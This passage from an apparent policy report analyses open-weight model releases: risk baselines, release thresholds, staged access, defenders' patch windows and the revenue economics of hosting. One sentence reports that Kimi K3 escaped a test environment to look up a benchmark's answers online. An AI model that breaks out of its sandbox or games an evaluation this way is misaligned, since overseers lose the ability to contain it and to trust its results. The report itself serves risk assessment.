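One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and recommended that they do so. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial risk assessments, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But its policy allowed it to reconsider its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

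The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) makes a similar comparison law. It excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that the public can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion by showing that another company's model gives the same answer. The exclusion also covers only information, not a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself.

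A fixed baseline stops the drift only if it comes with a limit. In the invented example, a limit of 3% would allow four releases, which bring the chance to 2.9%, and block the fifth. The fifth developer might reasonably complain that its model adds about as much risk as each of the others did. The limit also can't reduce the risk, because the first four models stay in circulation. Regulators would therefore need to set it well below the level they consider intolerable. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a developer may be unable to keep to a fixed standard if its competitors don't, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

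The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of risk before they calculate marginal risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, partly does this. Companies that sign it define risk levels in advance and describe what they would do if they reached each one. But each company defines its own levels, so the total risk across companies can still rise.

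Other rules would slow the drift without stopping it:

- *Marginal risk is BS* floats a cap on how fast a developer may increase risk. With enough time, the risk could still reach any level, and the cap would have to cover all developers together to prevent ten of them from using it ten times over.
- OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to relax safeguards after a rival does, but only if it stays more protective than that rival. This promise is worth little for an open model, since users can remove the safeguards.
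- The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of past releases calls for a different threshold. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier advances, the lighter checks will apply to increasingly capable models.

For comparison, Williams and colleagues mention a stricter principle from European transport regulation, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If a new train meets that standard and replaces an old one, total risk doesn't rise. But a new open model adds to the earlier ones, so a regulator who borrowed the principle would have to apply it to all of them together. Someone would need to keep a running total of risk across companies, and Williams and colleagues think gradual drift is especially plausible without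 a regulator or other body to do this.

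## When to withhold the weights: thresholds and staged release

No regulator adds up the risk across companies, so each developer sets its own release threshold, a level of capability or risk above which it keeps a model's weights private. These thresholds differ mainly in what they measure.

A capability threshold depends only on what the model can do. A developer might decide never to publish a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, even if such models are already online. An added-risk threshold also depends on what attackers already have, so a model that fails the test could pass it a few months later if attackers have gained similar tools by then. A readiness threshold depends on the people who would have to cope with the misuse. Under this rule, a developer could publish a strong hacking model once software makers had fixed most of the flaws it can find and hospitals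 and banks had installed the fixes.

These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. GLM-5.3 was well ahead of earlier open models at building exploits, so in August 2026 it would have failed a strict added-risk test. By November it might have passed, because other Chinese developers had published strong hacking models. A capability threshold would have led to the same decision in both months. The decision under a readiness threshold would have depended on how many computers had been repaired in between, which nobody has measured.

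### What developers have put in writing

Meta introduced the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. In each area, Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios that describe the attacker and the abilities they would need from a model. Meta then asks whether its model would "substantially contribute" to one of those scenarios. It tests a version without safety measures and rates the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. It then adds safeguards and rates the remaining risk. One of two senior executives decides whether to release the model.

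That last rating is a problem for open models, because many safeguards work only on the developer's own service. When Meta tested the first Muse Spark for its AI assistant, it found that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached the high level before safeguards. It released the model in the assistant with several layers of protection. On October 15, Meta published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes additional safety training and says that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", but it doesn't give the model's rating before safeguards. If version 1.2 is as capable in biology as the first Muse Spark, the release's safety depends heavily on refusals that other people can train away.

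In its policy of July 31, 2026, Thinking Machines considers both added risk and readiness. It asks whether the model is safe and whether "the ecosystem" is ready, meaning mainly the organisations that would have to patch systems or catch attacks. The company promises to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It judged Inkling mainly on added risk because Inkling was not among the most capable models, though it calls a finding about added risk important but not sufficient. The policy sets no capability level at which the weights must stay private.

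Moonshot applied an added-risk test to Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. The table shows the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
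|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

By these figures, the released model scored below the best open rival, and the uncut version would have beaten it. But the cuts removed only about a tenth of the model's score, which fits the earlier point that hacking skill develops from ordinary programming skill. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot can only have left the material out of the further training, and others can train the model on similar material. The result also depended on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Without it, Moonshot would have had to compare its 81% with a weaker model's score, and K3.1 Pro might have failed.

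Z.ai helped write a framework that recommends more conservative thresholds for open models, but announced no fixed threshold for GLM-5.3. It delayed the weights because it wanted security partners to evaluate the model before everyone else had it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their rivals to gpt-oss in 2025 without comparable safety tests.

OpenAI's threshold for gpt-oss was the High level in its safety policy, and its worst-case test suggested that the model would stay below that level. OpenAI requires safeguards for models at High, and users can remove safeguards from published weights, so High is in practice a ceiling for OpenAI's open releases. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and pairs them with protection against the theft of weights, so Google would be unlikely to publish the weights of a model that reaches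 those levels. Mistral signed the European code for advanced models, which lets it set its own risk levels.

| Developer | Main test | Point at which weights stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Capability | When safeguards can't bring the risk down far enough |
| OpenAI | Capability after worst-case training | High, in practice |
| Google | Capability | Implied by its rules on theft |
| Mistral | Its own risk levels | The European code leaves this to Mistral |
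| Thinking Machines | Added risk and readiness | None named |
| Moonshot | Added risk | None named for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | Readiness | None named for GLM-5.3 |

Most companies with fixed thresholds for withholding weights also sell closed models, so they have less to lose by withholding one model's weights than a company that built its reputation on openness.

Developers have sometimes withheld weights on safety grounds. OpenAI kept the largest version of GPT-2 private for about nine months in 2019, and Meta never published Voicebox, a 2023 speech model, because people could have used it to imitate voices. None of the seven companies appears to have promised to release a large language model and then permanently cancelled the release for safety reasons. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, but it doesn't publish Claude's weights anyway.

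### Release now, or wait?

A threshold gives a yes or no, but a developer can also publish later. Suppose that publishing now brings a chance p of a disaster, and that publishing in m months brings a smaller chance q, because defenders have had time to repair their systems. H is the cost of the disaster, and B is the benefit to the public of each month with open weights. Waiting is better when

(p − q) × H > B × m

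The left side is the expected harm that the delay avoids, and the right side is the benefit that it gives up.

As an invented example, let p be 1%, q 0.4%, H $50 billion, B $50 million and m four months. The delay avoids 0.6% of $50 billion, or $300 million, in expected harm and gives up four months at $50 million, or $200 million, so the developer should wait. If the disaster would cost $30 billion, the delay avoids only $180 million, and the developer should publish. The break-even cost is about $33 billion. Nobody can estimate the cost of a cyber disaster precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that figure, and the two probabilities are even less certain.

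The formula still shows what the decision depends on. For instance, if publishing helps defenders more than attackers, q may be higher than p, in which case there is no safety reason to wait.

The inequality also compares only one length of wait with no wait. A four-month wait can be better than none and still be too long, because defenders probably fix the easiest and most dangerous flaws first. The next table therefore assumes that each month of waiting lowers the chance of disaster by less than the month before. It keeps H at $50 billion.

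| Months waited | Chance of disaster | Harm avoided | Benefit given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | $125 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| 2 | 0.60% | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3 | 0.48% | $260 million | $150 million | $110 million |
| 4 | 0.40% | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |

Here the best wait is three months. The fourth month avoids $40 million of harm and costs $50 million.

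Delaying release is less worthwhile if a rival might publish an equally capable model. If another company did so tomorrow, attackers would have what they need and the delay would avoid almost no harm. A 50% chance of this reduces the expected harm avoided over four months from $300 million to $150 million, which is less than the $200 million given up by waiting. With these numbers, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a release exceeds one in three.

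But that reasoning leaves out that the rival's model would also give the public most of the benefits of open weights. If it is an equally good substitute for attackers and for everyone else, both sides of the inequality fall by half, to $150 million and $100 million, and waiting is still the better choice. The rival's release favours publishing only if attackers would switch to the rival's model more readily than ordinary users would.

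The company, however, loses customers to the rival while it waits. If it counted only its own profits, it would include those customers in B and leave out most of H, because a disaster would mostly harm other people. It would therefore publish too early, even if it had estimated every probability correctly.

### Waiting keeps the choice open

The formula assumes that the developer will publish after waiting, no matter what it learns. But the developer can still decide not to publish, which makes waiting more valuable.

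Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is much more dangerous than it looks. If it is, publishing it carries a 10% chance of disaster. If it isn't, there is no danger, so the overall chance is again 1%. Four months of testing will show whether the model is dangerous. With H at $30 billion, publishing now means $300 million in expected harm. Waiting gives up $200 million in benefits. There is also a 10% chance that the developer never publishes, which adds an average loss of $40 million if the model would have been useful for another eight months. Waiting therefore costs $240 million in total, so the developer should wait, although the simpler calculation favoured publishing at the same H and B. The example overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that the tests are always right.

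Developers do get surprises of this kind. Z.ai wrote in GLM-5.3's model card that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during the final rounds of training. Constantin reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had promised the weights by July 27, so if it kept to that date, the news came too late to affect the decision to release them.

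A published model can also become more dangerous with further training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says that every improvement came from additional training. On the attack-building test that Z.ai used, GLM-5.2 finished 29 tasks within two hours and GLM-5.3 finished 105. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 on June 16, two months before it announced GLM-5.3, and from then on any group with enough computing power and skill could have tried training it further. Few groups have either, but a developer that tests only the finished model, or fine-tunes it briefly, may miss how much more dangerous someone else could make it.

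The number of copies also grows quickly. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows 410,074 downloads in one month. Some are probably repeat downloads by automated systems, but Z.ai could not retrieve even a small fraction of the copies.

### Widening access in steps

A developer can get some of the benefits of openness before it releases a model's weights. In a staged release, it widens access step by step, for example from vetted partners to a paid service to public weights. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, publishing a small version in February 2019, then larger ones, and the full model in November.

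Thinking Machines suggests several intermediate steps, including a paid service that the developer monitors and hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt the model on the developer's machines without receiving the weights. The developer can also give vetted defenders access that others don't get. It moves to a more open step only when the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to build defences, but that each time access widens, more people who might misuse the models get in too. It also argues that the steps must be quick, because defenders learn little of lasting use from an outdated model.

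A monitored service shows the developer what people ask for, and hosted fine-tuning shows how the model changes when outsiders train it. The developer can still close an account or stop the release at either stage. But a patient attacker has good reason to behave well on the service and wait for the weights. A trial period with little misuse is therefore good evidence about careless misuse but weak evidence about the patient attackers who worry governments most.

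In 2026, the gap between first access and public weights was usually about two weeks.

| Model | First access | Weights public | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16, paid service | Promised by July 27 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, selected partners | August 28 | 14 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 10 or earlier, Meta's own service | October 15 | At least 66 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, paid service | November 4 | 12 |

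Z.ai described its plan for GLM-5.3 as "a staged approach to release", according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*. Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, and full access would follow two weeks later. Axios reported that Z.ai would also use the time to strengthen the model's safety controls. Ordinary customers may have been using the model at the same time as the partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which appeared before the weights were released, lists subscriptions and prices for the model on Z.ai's paid service.

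Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on schedule, on the evening of August 28. IT Home (2026), in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, reported that the company had completed two extra weeks of safety assessment. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an MIT licence, but the full model has its own, which requires a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to go through a security review before it sells access to the model. That condition affects a handful of giant hosts and does nothing to stop a criminal with a private copy. Z.ai admitted, in a post that Axios quoted, that it would lose control over how people used the model.

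Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on October 23 that the weights would follow by November 4. Moonshot also kept this promise, and TechNode reported the release the next morning. Moonshot earned money from the paid service in the meantime, so the delay would have made commercial sense even if the model had posed no danger.

Meta took longer to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. On August 10, when this was Meta's most advanced model on the market, Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to release them. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) said this would happen "in the next few weeks", but it took more than nine weeks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the model Meta published in October. The extra safety training may explain some of the delay. By then Meta was also selling a newer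 model, Muse Spark 1.3. When Meta launched that model in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Publishing each model after its successor goes on sale is also a kind of staged release, which gives defenders more time and protects the company's best product.

Z.ai and Moonshot announced the date for releasing the weights, the last stage, on the day the first stage began. They could have postponed the release if the tests had gone badly, but customers and competitors were expecting the weights, and a delay would have been embarrassing. Thinking Machines' policy is stricter as written because it makes release depend on evidence and sets no date.

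Two weeks is also too short for most independent testing. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its study 12 days after that. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's report on the previous model, is dated July 8, 22 days after those weights came out. Private testers may have given Z.ai results sooner, but governments and the public had to judge both releases when it was too late to change them. If Z.ai had given CAISI the same access as its partners and waited five weeks, the September assessment could have informed the decision.

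### Project Glasswing and the time defenders get

Open models usually trail closed ones by months, so defenders get some warning even without a staged release. If the developer of the leading closed model gives it to defenders first, they can use those months to prepare.

Anthropic tried this deliberately with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it announced the model and launched Project Glasswing, a coordinated effort in which selected organisations would use it for defence (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic was cautious because the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance.

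Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, 129 days after Mythos Preview. The weights became public 14 days later, 143 days after Mythos Preview, so Z.ai's delay lengthened the defenders' lead by about a tenth. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June, had cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which is also a lag of about four months.

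To use that time, someone has to find a flaw, confirm it and report it, and the software's maker has to write a patch. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the patch, which can take the longest. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, after patches became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already using. About 8% were still open after a year. These figures are a few years old. Organisations have most reason to fix flaws like these quickly, so they may take even longer over flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

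Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw 30 days into the project, and the software's maker took another 60 days to produce a patch. At Verizon's pace, half of the affected organisations would have installed it by day 145, two days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. If the partner found the flaw in mid-June, around day 70, the patch would have been public for only 13 days when attackers could download the model. Because there were more than 10,000 vulnerabilities to work through, many patches must have come late in the period, and some flaws probably had no patch.

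A lead of four or five months is long enough for a large technology company, which finds its own flaws and installs its own patches within days, but too short for an organisation that depends on many suppliers and updates its machines twice a year. Waiting another two weeks would hardly help such an organisation. Another six months might, but a rival could easily publish an equivalent model in that time.

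Patches also help attackers find flaws on machines that haven't installed them. Chmura expected Mythos to shorten the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation, and predicted more attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software.

The lead also covers only the flaws that the first model can find. In October, about six months after Glasswing began, people using GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the two serious PHP flaws. Either the project's partners had not looked at that part of PHP or Mythos Preview had missed the flaws. Each new generation of models will probably find more flaws, and defenders will again have until the next open release to fix them.

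Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged companies in a post called "The Defender's Window" to scan their own systems with AI before attackers did. OpenAI sells a product for this, but the advice applies whichever model a company uses.

A developer that makes release depend on readiness would have to say how much repair is enough. For instance, it could promise to withhold a hacking model until the makers of widely used software have patched 90% of the serious flaws the model can find, and half of users have installed the patches. It could measure the first figure with its own model and estimate the second from internet scans, which already show what versions of many programs are running. Thinking Machines, whose policy comes closest to this idea, gives no such figures. Z.ai announced how long it would wait before publishing GLM-5.3, but not what defenders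 had to achieve in that time.

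## Why revenue escapes the developer once weights are public

On August 26, 2026, Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, on OpenRouter and published its weights. Other hosts began selling the same model within hours, and their number reached 12 after a day and 26 by September 15. Eight of the 26 charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, according to 张's summary of Epoch AI research, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

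### How competition removes the profit

Hosts charge by the token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. They quote prices per million tokens and charge less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model writes. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced prices of $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output for GLM-5.3-Flash.

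Training a model costs the same whether it serves ten customers or ten million, while running it costs a little more with every token. Suppose running a model costs $0.50 per million tokens and the developer charges $1.00. The $0.50 margin goes towards paying for the training. If the model is closed, a competitor has to train its own before it can offer a lower price. If the weights are public, a host with similar chips can charge $0.90 and still make $0.40. Another host can then charge $0.80, and so on until the price is close to $0.50. The developer has to match these cuts or lose its customers, and either way it has less revenue to pay for training.

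If the training cost $500 million, the developer breaks even after

$500 million ÷ $0.50 per million tokens = 10¹⁵ tokens

To recover its money, the developer has to serve 10¹⁵ tokens, or a thousand trillion. The busiest model on OpenRouter in early November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, handled 53 trillion tokens in a week. At that rate, reaching the total would take about 19 weeks if the developer served all the traffic. If outside hosts took 60% of it, total use would have to reach 2.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take 47 weeks. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro after 14 weeks. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, so a popular model would get there sooner, but the developer still has to recover its money before customers move on to something newer.

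The example so far assumes a margin of $0.50. If competition halves that margin, the total rises to 5 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and if the price falls to the running cost, no amount of use pays for the training. A $0.50 margin is also high for a small model, since $0.50 is the full price of GLM-5.3-Flash's most expensive tokens. However, leading Chinese models may cost only about a tenth as much to train as their overseas rivals, according to *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026). A training bill of $50 million would divide every total here by ten.

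Publishing can still pay if it makes the model popular enough. The developer earns more from an open model when

open use × developer's share × open margin > closed use × closed margin

If the developer serves 40% of open use at an unchanged margin, open use has to be more than 2.5 times closed use for publishing the weights to earn it more. Total use of GLM-5.3-Flash grew by 17% over those 20 days, while the volume that Z.ai itself served fell by 70%. These figures don't show whether publishing was a mistake, because the weights were public from the first day and nobody knows how many people would have used a closed version.

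Prices don't always fall to the cost of running the model. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, good chips are scarce, and some developers run their own models more cheaply than anyone else can. DeepSeek, the best example, raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. 张 gives an estimated gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct service costs, excluding training) of 70% to 80% on DeepSeek's V4 models, and attributes much of it to efficient engineering. Rival hosts set the market price according to their own higher costs, and DeepSeek keeps the difference. Z.ai, which lacks this advantage, had a gross margin of 24.6% on the same kind of service in the first half of 2026.

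### Where the money goes

GLM-5.3-Flash was not unusual. In the 24 hours before September 16, outside hosts handled about 75% of OpenRouter's traffic for Z.ai's GLM-5 and 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). These hosts usually pay the developer no licence fee, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, cited in 虎嗅's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

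Hosting open models is now a substantial business. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large customers, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to an investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*. That is about as much as Moonshot earns, though some of Fireworks' revenue may come from models made by developers other than Moonshot.

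张 reports that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, but that figure probably covers only some of those customers. Estimates of DeepSeek's annual revenue range from $0.5 billion to $1 billion. If the 8% applied to all of that revenue, customers would be spending $6 billion to $12 billion a year on its models, and the upper figure is more than the seven leading Chinese developers earn together.

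Not all of the hosts' revenue is a loss to the developer. Moonshot doesn't have enough hardware to serve everyone who wants Kimi, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights expands its influence anyway. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) adds that overseas cloud companies, rather than the developer, pay for the chips they use to run the published models. Some of the hosts' customers would also never have sent their data to a company in Beijing.

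### Comparing revenues

In September 2026, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* concluded that Chinese AI companies were still far behind their American peers in revenue and profitability. The table gives Rhodium's estimates, as China Money Network reported them, of annual recurring revenue (a company's recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve). The last column divides investors' valuation of each company by that revenue.

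| Company | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 163 |

Including the video company Kuaishou, the Chinese total is $10.7 billion, about a tenth of the two American companies' total. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives the same proportion for six of these firms.

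The multiples mostly agree with other figures. In August, Moonshot was valued at $50 billion, or 50 times revenue of $1 billion. DeepSeek was valued at $74 billion, and its multiple of 163 implies revenue of $0.45 billion, which rounds to the figure in the table. But 张's summary of Epoch's research puts DeepSeek's revenue at about $1 billion, which would lower the multiple to 74. Investors are paying for expected growth, so a high multiple doesn't show that open models are a better business.

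The revenue figures are rough too. Annual recurring revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which gives a large number for a company that is growing fast. Z.ai's rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Its actual revenue for 2025 was $106 million, according to Fortune (2026). Companies also count revenue differently. OpenAI leaves out most of what its cloud partners keep, while Anthropic includes more of it, so OpenAI's figure could be up to $8 billion higher if it counted the way Anthropic does, according to China AI Map.

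The table also does not compare open developers with closed ones, since several of the Chinese firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, sell closed models too. According to EconoTimes, the figures for those two cover cloud computing and related businesses, although 张 describes them as mainly revenue from selling access to models.

### Other reasons for the gap

Openness may not fully explain a developer's low revenue, since ByteDance keeps its main models closed and still earns far less from them than OpenAI does from its own. In 2025 ByteDance's cloud business handled 49.5% of the language-model tokens on China's public clouds, by the market researcher IDC's count, yet it earned only about $221 million from selling model access.

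One reason is low prices. Rhodium found that leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, compared with $2 to $4 for the strongest Claude. Competition from hosts probably explains some of the difference, but customers in China also pay little for closed models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that text models earn little inside China, so developers depend on overseas demand for growth. MiniMax gets 73% of its revenue abroad and still makes large losses, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026).

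A developer whose open model trails the best closed models by a few months also loses more revenue than the short delay suggests. Most office work doesn't need the best model, and an investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. The remaining 5% can still account for most of the spending. 虎嗅 describes a developer in Dallas who pays $200 a month for three Chinese models that handle about 90% of his tasks, and $500 for Claude and ChatGPT to do the hardest planning and checking. Closed models took an even larger share of spending in June at Vercel, a company that routes requests from finished applications to many models. Open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens there but received less than 4% of the spending, so an average token on an open model cost about a tenth as much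 as one on a closed model.

Chinese developers are also short of chips. Rhodium estimates that China invests 15% to 20% as much as the United States in AI infrastructure, and says chip shortages have held that investment back. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with few chips trains weaker models and turns paying customers away. It also has more reason to publish its weights, because it can't serve the demand itself. Fortune (2026) describes the Chinese turn to open models as partly a response to scarce capital and computing power, so openness may result from low revenue as well as cause it.

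Distrust of Chinese suppliers is harder to measure. In an interview for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, said that Chinese open models tend to perform better but that she didn't know whether she wanted to provide them to customers. Lawyers also point to data protection rules as a major obstacle to sales abroad. Using an American host removes part of the worry, because the customer's data never reaches China, but then the host gets the money. Distrust gives customers a reason to choose such a host, and public weights let the host run the model. Without public weights, though, the developer might not have made the sale either.

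### What companies actually buy

Some companies have cut their AI spending sharply by switching to open Chinese models. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, had been spending more on Claude each month than on wages. It moved to DeepSeek V4 in June and said its costs fell by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending almost in half. 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) describes both cases, but also cites a survey that suggests they are unusual. The investment firm Menlo Ventures asked nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies about more than $4 billion of spending. Open models received only 4% of what their companies spent on models. Chinese models received 89% of that 4%, so distrust of Chinese models doesn't seem to stop companies that have already decided to use an open model.

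Payment records show the same slow start. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* covers American firms that use its expense software. In June 2026, 5.8% of the firms that bought any AI paid for a platform that serves many models, up from 4.5% in January. This is an imperfect measure of open-model use because those platforms also sell closed models, and a firm can run an open model on its own machines without paying a platform.

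Developers are much keener on open models than those figures suggest. In Mozilla's survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. As obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing and 23% the difficulty of deployment, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. A company that downloads a model for free must still choose hardware, test the model and keep it running. Ai2's Iz Beltagy told Kulp that open models appeal most to regulated firms that must keep data in-house and to firms that use enough AI for the savings to matter.

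### Do open weights slow investment?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, claims that open weights slow investment in AI by reducing its returns. For example, suppose a closed model costs $500 million to train and earns $100 million a month after running costs, until its successor replaces it after six months. It earns $600 million in total, a profit of $100 million. But suppose an open model of equal quality appears after four months and forces prices down, so the closed model earns only $40 million in each of the last two months. The total drops to $480 million, which is $20 million less than the training cost, and an investor who foresaw this loss would not have funded the training.

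Something like this may already be happening. Cynthia Zhang, the investor who spoke to Yicai Global, said that a leading American model is highly profitable for only about six months before prices begin to fall. Open developers are exposed as well. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days. Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet published them, so investors may have been reacting more to a better competitor than to an open one.

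The counterargument is that cheaper models increase demand. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026) reports that the brokerage CLSA applied the idea to Chinese models, which in September accounted for about 65% of the tokens used on OpenRouter and 30% of the spending, at prices roughly 80% below those of American models. For example, an agent that reads every customer complaint may be worth running at $0.10 a task but not at $2.

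However, after an 80% price cut, customers have to use five times as many tokens for sellers to take in as much money as before. Coinbase's bill fell by nearly half even though its token use kept growing quickly, so the sellers lost revenue, at least at first. And if the extra money goes to hosts and chip makers, investment in data centres could rise while the companies that train models find it harder to raise funds. Ball's claim and the reply could then both be right about different kinds of investment.

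So far, the leading closed developers show no visible slowdown. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Open models overtook closed ones on some platforms in the same months. But revenue might have grown faster without them, and they account for only 4% of American companies' spending on models, which may still be too little to have had much effect. Open models more plausibly slow a second-rank closed developer, whose model an open one can match within weeks, than Anthropic.

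Better data on three things would help to settle the question. The most useful would be customers' records of requests, which would show whether tokens on an open model replaced tokens on a closed one or were used for work that nobody would otherwise have done. Closed developers' margins on particular tasks, before and after an open model caught up, would show how far returns fall. Investors' decisions are the hardest to observe, because nobody publishes a list of cancelled training runs. Share prices offer a partial substitute when a developer unexpectedly publishes, or withholds, the weights of a model already on sale. Investors would already know the model's abilities, so if competitors' shares fell on the day the weights were published, the fall would mostly reflect the cost of openness.

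## How developers of open models earn money

Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, so it must publish accounts, which show in unusual detail what a developer of open models earns and from whom. In 2025, almost three quarters of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% came from its online service, where customers pay per request or subscribe.

The table draws on Z.ai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its former English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and on its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The 2026 margin on the online service comes from The Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI*, and the 2026 margin on installed models is calculated from the other figures. Amounts are in millions of yuan, at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

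| | 2025, audited | First half of 2026, unaudited |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the online service | 190 | 825 |
| Gross margin on the online service | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| Revenue from installed models | 534 | 129 |
| Gross margin on installed models | 48.8% | about 38% |
| Research and development | 3,180 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 4,718 | 2,072 |

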